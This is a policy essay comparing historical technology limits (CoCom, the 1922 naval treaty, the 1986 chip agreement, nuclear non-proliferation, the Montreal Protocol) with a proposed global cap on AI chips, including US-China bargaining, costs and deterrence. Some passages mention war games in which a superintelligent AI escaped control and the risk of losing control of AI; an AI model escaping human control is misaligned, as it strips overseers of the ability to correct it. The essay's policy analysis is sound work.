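**The Toshiba-Kongsberg case.** In 1981 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape a ship's propeller 30 feet across. CoCom banned machine tools that could move along three or more axes independently. These had nine, but King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government they had two. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told its own government that they were for the simpler two-axis machine. The Soviet navy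 used the equipment to make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to track.

Two accounts explain how the sale came to light. In one, an employee of a small Japanese trading company that had helped arrange it informed CoCom after trying to blackmail his colleagues. In the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the sale. Neither account involves an inspection. A physical check of the machines, like the laboratory tests that the United States now requires for H200 chips bound for China, would have shown that the paperwork was false before the machines left Japan.

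The case became a scandal in 1987. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Merton doubts one widely used $30 billion figure because it came mostly from assuming that the United States would have to replace its whole fleet of nuclear submarines. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. Toshiba had at first turned the Soviet buyers down but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling them similar equipment. Norwegian police then found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

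CoCom's members closed it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members and a common control list, but each government decides for itself what to license, and no member can veto another's exports. Members mainly exchange information about their sales. Russia is a member and has obstructed updates to the list, while China has never joined. Even a stronger body would have struggled to control computers. The National Academies' *High-Performance Computing* points out that leading-edge machines become mainstream within a few years, which is why the thresholds for supercomputers kept rising.

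### The naval treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning large new battleship fleets that they could barely afford. At a conference in Washington, they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The agreement, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), barred new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) from exceeding 35,000 tons or carrying guns larger than 16 inches. It also capped each country's total capital-ship tonnage at 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The United States could therefore replace its fleet with up to fifteen ships of the largest size, and Japan with up to nine.

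The treaty also stopped most construction of capital ships for ten years, known as the building holiday. The three largest navies had to scrap dozens of ships, starting by removing their guns, ammunition and other essential equipment within six months. Members could not build oversized warships for other countries or transfer their own to foreign navies. This closed off the obvious way around the limit, because the five members had nearly all the shipyards able to build a battleship.

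The powers scrapped their ships as promised, and naval budgets fell. The three largest navies started no new battleships until 1937, except for two British ones that the treaty expressly allowed. In a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, the members gave up their right to lay down replacements from 1931 to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

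Countries shifted their competition to whatever the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 left open. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build, and navies soon built cruisers right up to the size limit. The members failed to agree on cruiser numbers at Geneva in 1927 and succeeded only in London three years later. They also put effort into aircraft carriers, which had a more generous allowance. The treaty let each country convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. Two Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

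Members reported the dates and dimensions of new ships to one another, and no inspectors checked the reports. Japan and Italy both understated the weight of some of their cruisers. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to use a British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit but did nothing about it. The overweight cruisers didn't cause the treaty to collapse, and battleships were far too big to hide.

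Politics in Japan ended the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. Japan had accepted a smaller fleet in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would not fortify most of their Pacific islands, but a faction of its admirals never accepted the bargain. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the faction drove supporters of the treaties out of influential posts after 1930, and Japan began to demand a fleet as large as the American and British ones. It gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal at the end of 1934, walked out of the next conference in January 1936, and was free of the limits that December.

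The United States and Britain made little effort to save the naval treaty system. They were sure they could win an arms race, and by the mid-1930s governments that had seen spending on warships as waste in the 1920s saw it as a way out of the Depression. Fleet sizes had also become a measure of national status, so Japan increasingly resented its smaller share.

Construction resumed almost immediately once the limits ended. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. In November Japan began *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old maximum. Its designers had started work around the time Japan gave notice. New battleships took around four years to build, so the other navies had time to respond. By contrast, a working fab can produce a chip that has already been designed in months.

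### The semiconductor agreement of 1986

The only precedent that limited chip production came from a trade dispute. By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies made more than three-quarters of the world's DRAM, the ordinary memory used in computers. American companies accused them of selling it below cost, and most of the American companies, including Intel, stopped making it. In an agreement with the United States in September 1986, Japan promised to stop below-cost sales there and in other countries. The US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company based on that company's costs. In a confidential letter, Japan also acknowledged an American expectation that foreign companies would reach 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years.

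A minimum price is hard to maintain if factories make more than customers will buy at that price. American officials soon found Japanese memory chips selling below the agreed price in other Asian markets. Early in 1987 MITI, Japan's trade ministry, told the companies to cut production of 256-kilobit DRAM, the main type at the time. This was "administrative guidance", an informal instruction that companies usually followed because they depended on the ministry's goodwill. In April President Reagan still imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, because of the underpriced chips and foreign chipmakers' low sales in Japan.

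Memory prices, which normally fall every year, rose in 1987 and 1988, and computer makers could not get enough chips. Japanese production cuts were one cause. Demand was also recovering from a slump, and manufacturers were switching to one-megabit chips, which were difficult to make at first. Economists still disagree about how much each contributed. American computer companies paid higher prices partly because of a policy meant to help American chipmakers, while the Japanese companies that had cut production made unusually large profits.

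South Korea, which the agreement did not cover, gained most in the long run. Samsung had begun making DRAM in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron, and had lost money for years. The high prices of 1988 helped pay for its expansion. By 1992 it was the world's largest DRAM maker, and later in the decade South Korea overtook Japan. Samsung would probably have grown without the agreement, because it was willing to invest through slumps, but the shortage came at a very good time for it. Samsung and SK Hynix, which began as Hyundai's chip business in 1983, now dominate HBM.

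Production cuts lasted only months. When the two governments renewed the agreement in 1991, they dropped the minimum prices and kept the target for foreign sales. The European Community had complained that Japan's controls on cheap sales to other countries raised prices in Europe too. In 1988 a panel of the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, found that these controls illegally restricted exports. Governments that capped AI chips would have to rely on the national security exception in trade law or change the law.

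The agreement shows that a government can cut chip production quickly if its companies dominate the market, and that the resulting high prices reward producers the limit doesn't cover. Samsung was able to enter the market by licensing a design and buying equipment. Advanced AI chips are far harder for a newcomer to make, but China's chipmakers are already in business and would benefit as Samsung did if a production cap left them out.

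### Nuclear non-proliferation

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, works like tracked production. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, but they can build reactors and produce fuel if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material. Inspectors check a country's records against their own measurements and counts, and use seals and cameras between visits. For highly enriched uranium, they aim to detect the diversion of any amount containing at least 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

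This system took a long time to build. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members agreed on the model for today's inspections only in the early 1970s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the gap at thirteen years. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and lists equipment that members should sell only under safeguards. Like CoCom, it depends on consensus and has no power to punish. In 2008 it granted India an exemption.

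For years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited mainly the nuclear sites that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly inspected. The IAEA then designed the Additional Protocol, a stronger, voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and test dust for traces of uranium.

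Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how to get around suppliers' restrictions. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor to a uranium-enrichment company and took home designs for the company's centrifuges, which separate uranium-235. Pakistan bought the parts from European companies, often before export controls covered them. From the 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It spread orders among workshops and middlemen in several countries, including Malaysia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, so that each order looked like ordinary engineering work. Western intelligence services had penetrated the network by 2003, when they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya stopped and searched, but by then it had operated for more than fifteen years.

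In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but controls on supply are only part of the reason. The United States promised to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan, and it put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes. Nuclear weapons are also expensive and bring few benefits to most countries. But the controls made a bomb slower and riskier to build, which gave diplomats time to work.

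Belfield proposes a similar treaty for chips, under which members would sell the most advanced chips in large numbers only to countries that met international safety rules. This follows Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on inspections. Belfield admits that the scheme would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production, and that excluded countries would resent it, as many resent the nuclear treaty. The scheme would restrict who gets chips but would not cap global production.

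### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a production stop that worked. It covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Governments originally agreed to freeze CFC production at its 1986 level, then halve it by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence of damage grew, they tightened the schedule, and developed countries stopped almost all CFC production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

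The Montreal Protocol's cap on CFCs applied to a weighted total, much like a cap on computing power. Governments multiplied the tonnes of each CFC by its ozone-depleting potential, which is 1 for CFC-11 and 0.8 for CFC-113, so a country that made 100 tonnes less CFC-11 could make 125 tonnes more CFC-113. If members fail to reach consensus, they can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds every member without new ratification. A chip treaty with its numbers in an annex could use the same procedure.

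A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont had opposed regulation but backed an international limit in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. The best substitutes were not yet on the market, although chemists knew which compounds to try. Companies had little reason to develop more expensive chemicals until the treaty guaranteed them customers.

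Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing access to supplies and export markets. Richer countries paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' extra costs. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty, and production of the chemicals on the original list is down by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by around 2040.

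Some people still cheated. In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs into the United States for air conditioning in older cars. A more serious case came to light in 2018, when American government scientists reported that CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Somebody had to be producing more, although countries claimed to have almost stopped making it.

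Investigators from an environmental group then found Chinese foam factories using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 an international team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace the source. They compared the amounts of CFC-11 carried by winds from different directions, and calculated that eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. This increase came mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and accounted for around half or more of the global rise. After China acted against the producers, emissions fell back to roughly their earlier level by 2019.

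The extra emissions from eastern China were only about 2% of the world's CFC-11 emissions at their late-1980s peak, so the treaty easily survived them. But illegal production had probably gone on for about five years before anyone reported it, and scientists noticed only because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere and has no large natural source. A hidden stock of AI chips emits no comparable gas that would reveal it, and many forecasters expect dangerous AI in less than five years.

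### How AI chips compare

| | What governments limited | Who controlled supply | How cheating came to light | How long it held | Why it ended or lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Sales of advanced goods to communist countries | The United States and its allies | Informers, spies and police | 1950–1994, with many exceptions | The Soviet bloc collapsed |
| Naval treaty | Size, guns and total tonnage of the largest warships | Five naval powers | Intelligence and a chance visit to a dockyard | 1922–1936 | Japan wanted an equal fleet, and the others expected to win a race |
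| 1986 chip agreement | Export prices and, briefly, output of memory chips | Japanese companies | Cheap chips on sale abroad | Minimum prices until 1991 | It angered customers and helped competitors |
| Nuclear controls | Bombs, with inspection of material and equipment | A few dozen exporting countries | Inspectors, spies and seized cargo | Since 1970 | Most countries feel safer if their neighbours have no bomb |
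| Montreal Protocol | Production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals | A few large chemical companies | Air measurements and customs cases | Since 1989 | Cheap substitutes, financial help and a trade ban on outsiders |

AI chips have the most concentrated supply of any of these technologies. Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. Nobody can get an EUV machine or a stack of HBM by sending a drawing to a workshop, as Khan could when he needed a usable centrifuge part from Malaysia.

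Chips also wear out faster than battleships, which served for twenty years or more, and uranium-235, which lasts practically forever. A secret stock of chips would therefore lose its value sooner.

AI chips differ from CFCs most in that they have no harmless substitute. A refrigerator works equally well with another gas, so the treaty cost most people very little, and the replacements did much less damage to ozone. If a limit made chips scarce, companies would invest more in efficient software and other kinds of hardware, and a successful substitute would bring back the danger the limit was meant to prevent. Chipmakers also have far more to lose than DuPont did, since TSMC now earns much of its revenue from AI chips.

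Nuclear inspectors can rely on a physical difference between civilian and military material. Most power reactors use uranium with 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. The same AI chip can train a model that reads X-rays or one that helps design better AI, and inspectors can't tell from the hardware which it is used for. Unlike the naval treaty, a chip limit therefore restricts useful work along with dangerous work.

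Governments also had better evidence of the danger in these cases. They knew what a nuclear bomb had done to Hiroshima. Chemists had predicted since 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985. When countries signed the Montreal agreement two years later, nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and experts disagree about whether it would be dangerous. A serious AI accident could give governments stronger evidence, but waiting for one is risky because the first could be too severe to recover from.

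The Washington Naval Treaty is the most useful guide to how companies and governments would respond to a chip limit. It restricted the most visible measures of naval strength, and competition moved to cruisers, carriers and submarines. Competition in AI would probably shift much faster. Naval officers took most of two decades to learn how powerful carriers were, while Nvidia redesigned its chips for China within weeks or months of each new rule.

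### Technologies that nobody built

Governments and companies have also abandoned technologies without a treaty. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has compiled a long list of possible cases. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft and on weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Soviet leaders abandoned OGAS, a plan for a nationwide computer network. Maas also counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, and they later gave up most of them.

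Maas argues that people underestimate how often this happens. People remember the weapons that armies used, but a cancelled project may leave only a footnote or no public record. Historians may also assume that a cancelled technology could never have worked, even if the people who cancelled it thought it would. Several of these technologies once looked inevitable, as advanced AI does to many people now.

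Critics can answer that a list of successes shows only that restraint is possible. Judging how likely it is would require counting the failures too, and there are many. In 1899 the great powers agreed at The Hague not to fire projectiles filled with poison gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders in 1915, which did not technically break the ban, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. In 1946 the United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear facilities, but the plan failed within a few years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. A defector exposed its scale in 1989.

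Many items on the list were also easy to give up. A nuclear-powered aircraft was heavy, expensive and dangerous to its crew, and missiles soon did its job better. Teller's bomb would have had almost no military use beyond those of smaller bombs. The relevant cases are those in which a government turned down something it badly wanted and believed would work. These are fewer and harder to identify, but Sweden is one of the better examples. It had the scientists and reactors for a bomb and did years of weapons research, but its leaders decided in the 1960s that the country would be safer without one.

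Maas accepts much of this. Projects were easiest to stop when a single institution controlled them, the work was long and uncertain, and nobody could make money along the way. AI has many developers and earns large revenues at every stage, so Maas expects restraint to be harder. Maas also does not claim that restraint would be wise. The same bias affects the five cases above, because each is a limit that governments adopted. For each one, there were other proposals that were never signed, and a worldwide limit on AI chips is still an unsigned proposal.

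## Getting states to agree, and what it would cost

Four governments could stop nearly all of the world's accelerator production. Companies based in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea make almost all of the processors and memory, and China has the only separate supply chain. The Netherlands, Japan and Germany matter more for how long a limit would last, because other countries would need their machines and materials to rebuild the industry.

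If AI is as dangerous as supporters of a limit believe, a limit would make all seven safer. Their other gains and losses differ greatly.

| Government | What it controls | Other gains | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, Google, Micron, Intel and most AI data centres | Keeps its lead in working chips | Growth of that lead, chip sales and stock market wealth |
| China | Huawei, SMIC and CXMT | Avoids a race in which it starts behind | Its chance of catching up |
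| Taiwan | TSMC | Less risk of a war over AI | Much of TSMC's revenue and some strategic importance |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung | Influence over the terms | HBM sales, though its factories could make ordinary memory |
| Netherlands | ASML | Influence over the terms | Orders for EUV machines |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron and makers of photoresist | Influence over the terms | Equipment sales and customers for its new fabs |
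| Germany | Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors | Influence over the terms | Some of Zeiss's sales |

Taiwan would lose the most relative to its size. Many Taiwanese regard the chip industry as a "silicon shield" that gives the United States a reason to defend the island and China a reason not to bomb it. TSMC would still make most of the world's phone and laptop chips, so a ban on AI chips would weaken this protection but not end it.

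Having Taiwan sign would be awkward too, because China claims the island and objects when anyone treats it as a state. Negotiators have got around this before. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites although Taiwan isn't a member.

The supplier countries also have leverage. Forethought suggests that they could demand access to the best American AI in return for continuing to send chips to the United States. Later they might demand switches to disable American data centres if the United States broke the deal. They could press for a chip limit in the same way, but the United States could threaten each of them separately with tariffs or the loss of military protection.

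### The bargain between the United States and China

Neither of the two leading AI powers can achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused and nobody else did, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

A simple game shows why the United States and China might both want a limit and still fail to agree on one. Suppose winning a race to superintelligence is worth 100 points to a government and losing is worth nothing. If both race, the United States has a 70% chance of winning because it has more chips. If only one races, it wins. If both accept a limit, the United States gets 60 points, because it keeps its lead but can't extend it. China gets 40, because it avoids defeat but may never catch up.

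Finally, suppose that any race has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. If both race, the United States can then expect 0.8 × 70 = 56 points, and China 0.8 × 30 = 24.

| | China accepts a limit | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States accepts a limit** | US 60, China 40 | US 0, China 80 |
| **United States races** | US 80, China 0 | US 56, China 24 |

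Both states do better under a shared limit than in a race, but each does best if it races while the other complies. So neither should sign unless it can catch the other cheating.

The result depends on how dangerous each government thinks a race would be. With these point values, the United States prefers a shared limit to a race only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 14%. Above 40% it no longer gains by cheating, and above 60% China doesn't either. If a catastrophe is scored at minus 100 points instead of zero, these thresholds fall to about 6%, 20% and 30%.

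China's confidence matters as much. If its leaders thought they had a 60% chance of winning, they would expect 48 points from a race and refuse a limit worth 40. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, believes they are in roughly this position. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he guesses that they don't take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side. He expects them to become more interested in a deal if they realise they are not catching up. Overall, he thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because the country in the lead is more likely to think things are fine.

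In an online exchange with the AI Futures Project, one critic doubted that China would ever feel so threatened. China leads in electricity, batteries, drones and industrial robots, and its leaders may not believe that an eight-month gap in AI models could ruin them.

The terms of the limit would also change the 60–40 split. According to Forethought, Plan A assumes that the United States would have 80% of the world's computing power before the deal and China 8%. Under the plan, their shares would be 35% and 20% by 2040. A production stop would instead keep the ratio at ten to one. Friedman argues that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment, and that Washington is most likely to reject the very concessions that would attract Beijing.

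Unequal quotas might offer a compromise. Suppose a cap allowed 45 million H100-equivalents a year, with 60% going to the United States and 20% to China. Starting from Plan A's shares and today's estimated stock, the ratio of US to Chinese chips would fall from 10:1 to about 3.5:1 in five years. But the naval treaty of 1922 also used fixed ratios, and Japan came to resent its smaller share.

Some Americans reject any such deal. The defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. It compares this with German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles. The risk of cheating is a good reason to refuse a deal based on promises, but not a deal that lets inspectors into fabs.

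Kokotajlo points out that China's government may not know where smuggled chips are, so it could not prove its good faith even if it wanted a deal. He favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

### Where diplomacy stands

Official American policy is far from supporting a chip limit. The White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

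China is friendlier to cooperation but not to restrictions on hardware. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the government objected to countries using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. It was complaining about American export controls, and would probably judge a worldwide limit by whether it bound the United States equally.

The two presidents have made some modest agreements:

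- In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".
- In Shenzhen they agreed on "minimum guardrails", as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without defining it.
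- They also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that China and the United States will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new American chip controls will test the improvement in relations. None of these agreements limits chip production.

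Other countries are discussing AI safety rules rather than chip production. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also wanted shared regional pools of GPUs for countries that have few. Many governments therefore want more chips and would need a good reason to support a cap. On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Those methods could help a chip treaty, but he was talking about AI systems, not chips.

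Support for preparing a slowdown is growing inside the industry. The signatories of a July statement, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

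Kokotajlo expects governments to consider much stronger measures after a serious incident. His group has run about 100 war games, and in many of them the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, usually after a superintelligent AI had already escaped control. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. For instance, the US government could require its companies to use 80% of their computing power for serving customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%, and would slow China too because its companies copy so much from American ones.

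### Offers to companies and smaller states

Scher and colleagues propose to attract states mainly by offering access to chips, which countries outside the agreement could not buy. Astral Codex Ten describes a more generous offer in Plan A, under which smaller countries would also host data centres and receive a share of the wealth AI creates.

A production stop would leave no new chips to offer smaller states, so they would need a share of the existing ones. Setting aside 5% of an estimated 53 million H100-equivalents would give 150 countries about 18,000 each. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, buying these chips from their owners would cost about $80 billion.

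Compensating chipmakers for lost sales would cost much more. Nvidia reported $51 billion in data-centre revenue for the three months to October 2025. If spending has nearly doubled since then, as the growth in computing power suggests, its data-centre sales are now around $400 billion a year. More than 70% of that is left after production costs, so fully compensating Nvidia would cost at least $280 billion a year, or about 0.8% of US GDP. Governments would probably pay only part of it, or offer contracts for other products. Memory makers would need less help because they could sell more ordinary memory.

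Scher and colleagues would combine these offers with sanctions and visa bans for countries that refused to join. They also suggest starting with confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. This phased approach is more realistic than asking for the whole agreement at once, but it gives chipmakers time to stockpile.

### Deterrence without trust

Countries might also restrain one another by threatening sabotage. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed a standoff they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* explains the reasoning. If one country rushes to build superintelligence and loses control of it, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it can threaten the survival of the rest. Either way, its rivals have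 a reason to sabotage the project, by hacking it or, if necessary, bombing its data centres. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

The threat works only if rivals can detect the project, stop it in time and convince everyone that they would. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects arguments for and against such assumptions. It notes that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia can't otherwise compete in AI. Private companies also make many key decisions in the United States, so a threat aimed at the government may not reach the people making them.

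One obvious objection is that the threat could start the war it is meant to prevent. Plan A uses foreign data centres and remote switches to try to reduce this danger. Kokotajlo argues that if American data centres stayed near Washington, China would have to fire missiles at the United States to destroy them. He admits that even his version could lead to a world war.

The critic who debated the AI Futures Project thinks this is a poor copy of nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but nothing comparable would show that an AI project had become dangerous, and experts would disagree about whether it had. A government might also use the switch for other reasons. For example, China could gain an advantage by destroying both sides' data centres if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. The critic also objected that Plan A provides no way to settle disputes except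 bargaining and threats between the two presidents. The AI Futures Project replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals.

Forethought adds that destroying data centres would not be enough, because a country with working fabs and robot factories could quickly build more. The threat would have to cover the fabs and factories too, and carrying it out would destroy most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could decide when to bomb, so that nervous leaders could not hold back. This would conflict with what Trump and Xi have just agreed about military decisions.

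Deterrence suits a production stop better, because violating one takes longer. If inspectors noticed the first new wafers, other countries would have around seven months to impose sanctions or withdraw ASML's engineers before any accelerators shipped. They would have little reason to bomb anything unless the violating country already had enough chips to be dangerous.

### Legal powers

American export-control law already covers foreign fabs such as TSMC's. The US government has also used it against an American AI developer. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply.

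Export law does not stop a company from making a chip in Arizona and selling it in Texas. The closest existing power to do so is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct materials and factory capacity towards national defence. The Commerce Department's regulations under the act allow orders to stop or reduce production of an item. But Congress passed the act to get the armed forces what they need, and chipmakers would surely challenge an order meant to keep everyone from getting the chips.

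A president who acted without clear authority might lose in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without permission from Congress. A new law would be safer, like the one Congress passed in 1990 to end production of CFCs. Congress might not owe chipmakers compensation for a ban. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court decided that a state could ban brewing without paying the brewers. A government that took over the factories, however, would have to pay.

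Existing export laws cover more of what other suppliers make, because they export most of it. The Dutch government could stop nearly all sales of EUV machines by refusing export licences, and Taiwan and South Korea could do much the same for accelerators and HBM. New domestic laws matter most in the United States, which both makes AI chips and uses them on a large scale. China does too, but its government can give orders to its chipmakers more easily.

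The United States can join a treaty only with the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make a weaker agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, little more than two years after it took effect.

### What a limit would cost

Companies are spending about $840 billion a year on American data centres and their equipment, or 2.5% of US GDP. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the effect on the economy is much smaller. He ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of the increase went on imports, which don't count towards GDP. The rest came to 0.3% of GDP, and the model's estimate of the investment's total effect was also about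 0.3%. Including the extra consumer spending encouraged by the rise in AI stocks brought the estimate to 0.6%.

Furman's model predicts that if the boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which would not cause a recession. A production stop could do more damage, because it would also end the AI chip purchases that were part of the trend before the boom. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to show small effects and has important limitations in dealing with supply chains and the financial system. A sudden ban on the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies would strain both supply chains and the financial system.

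The extra US imports equal 1% of GDP, or more than $300 billion a year, and this money is income for the exporting countries. It is roughly a third of the size of Taiwan's economy, though only part of it goes to Taiwan. Taiwan and South Korea would therefore suffer a deeper slump than the United States, so compensation between countries is more important than it appears from the US figures alone.

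These estimates leave out what people do with AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effects on productivity and jobs appear small so far.

Most of the cost would be lost economic growth. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on the AI buildout from 2025 to 2032, and investors expect a return on it. A stop would cancel much of that spending, though the money could go elsewhere. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved further, it would change the world over the next twenty years as much as the internet did. If so, a stop would give up the added benefits of better AI but keep many of the benefits of current models.

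In science and medicine, the limits would hold back general models more than specialised tools. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU v3 cores, which together had about the peak speed of eight H100s. Two of the company's researchers won a share of a Nobel Prize for the model's predictions of protein shapes. Researchers could go on building specialised tools of this size for decades, if they could afford the chips. But they would go without the stronger general models that might plan experiments or discover drugs on their own.

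Whether the limits are worth delaying the benefits of better AI depends mainly on how much the delay would reduce the risk of human extinction, and some people think it would not reduce that risk at all. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would prevent 1% of these deaths, 600,000 more people would die for each year it was delayed. If a year's delay also reduced the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 820,000 lives on average among the 8.2 billion people now alive.

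### Who would control the chips

A limit could also give dangerous power to whoever enforces it. An AI computing expert who had a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls argues that strict control of the world's computing power could produce a permanent dictatorship, especially while many democracies are weakening. He thinks this could be worse than extinction.

He rejects the comparison between AI chips and uranium. Inspectors can check that a power plant uses its uranium only to make electricity, and nobody has to monitor the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and he spent months looking for a way to block only the dangerous ones without intruding on everyone's privacy before concluding that there probably wasn't one. He still supports some export controls and rules that make sellers identify their customers.

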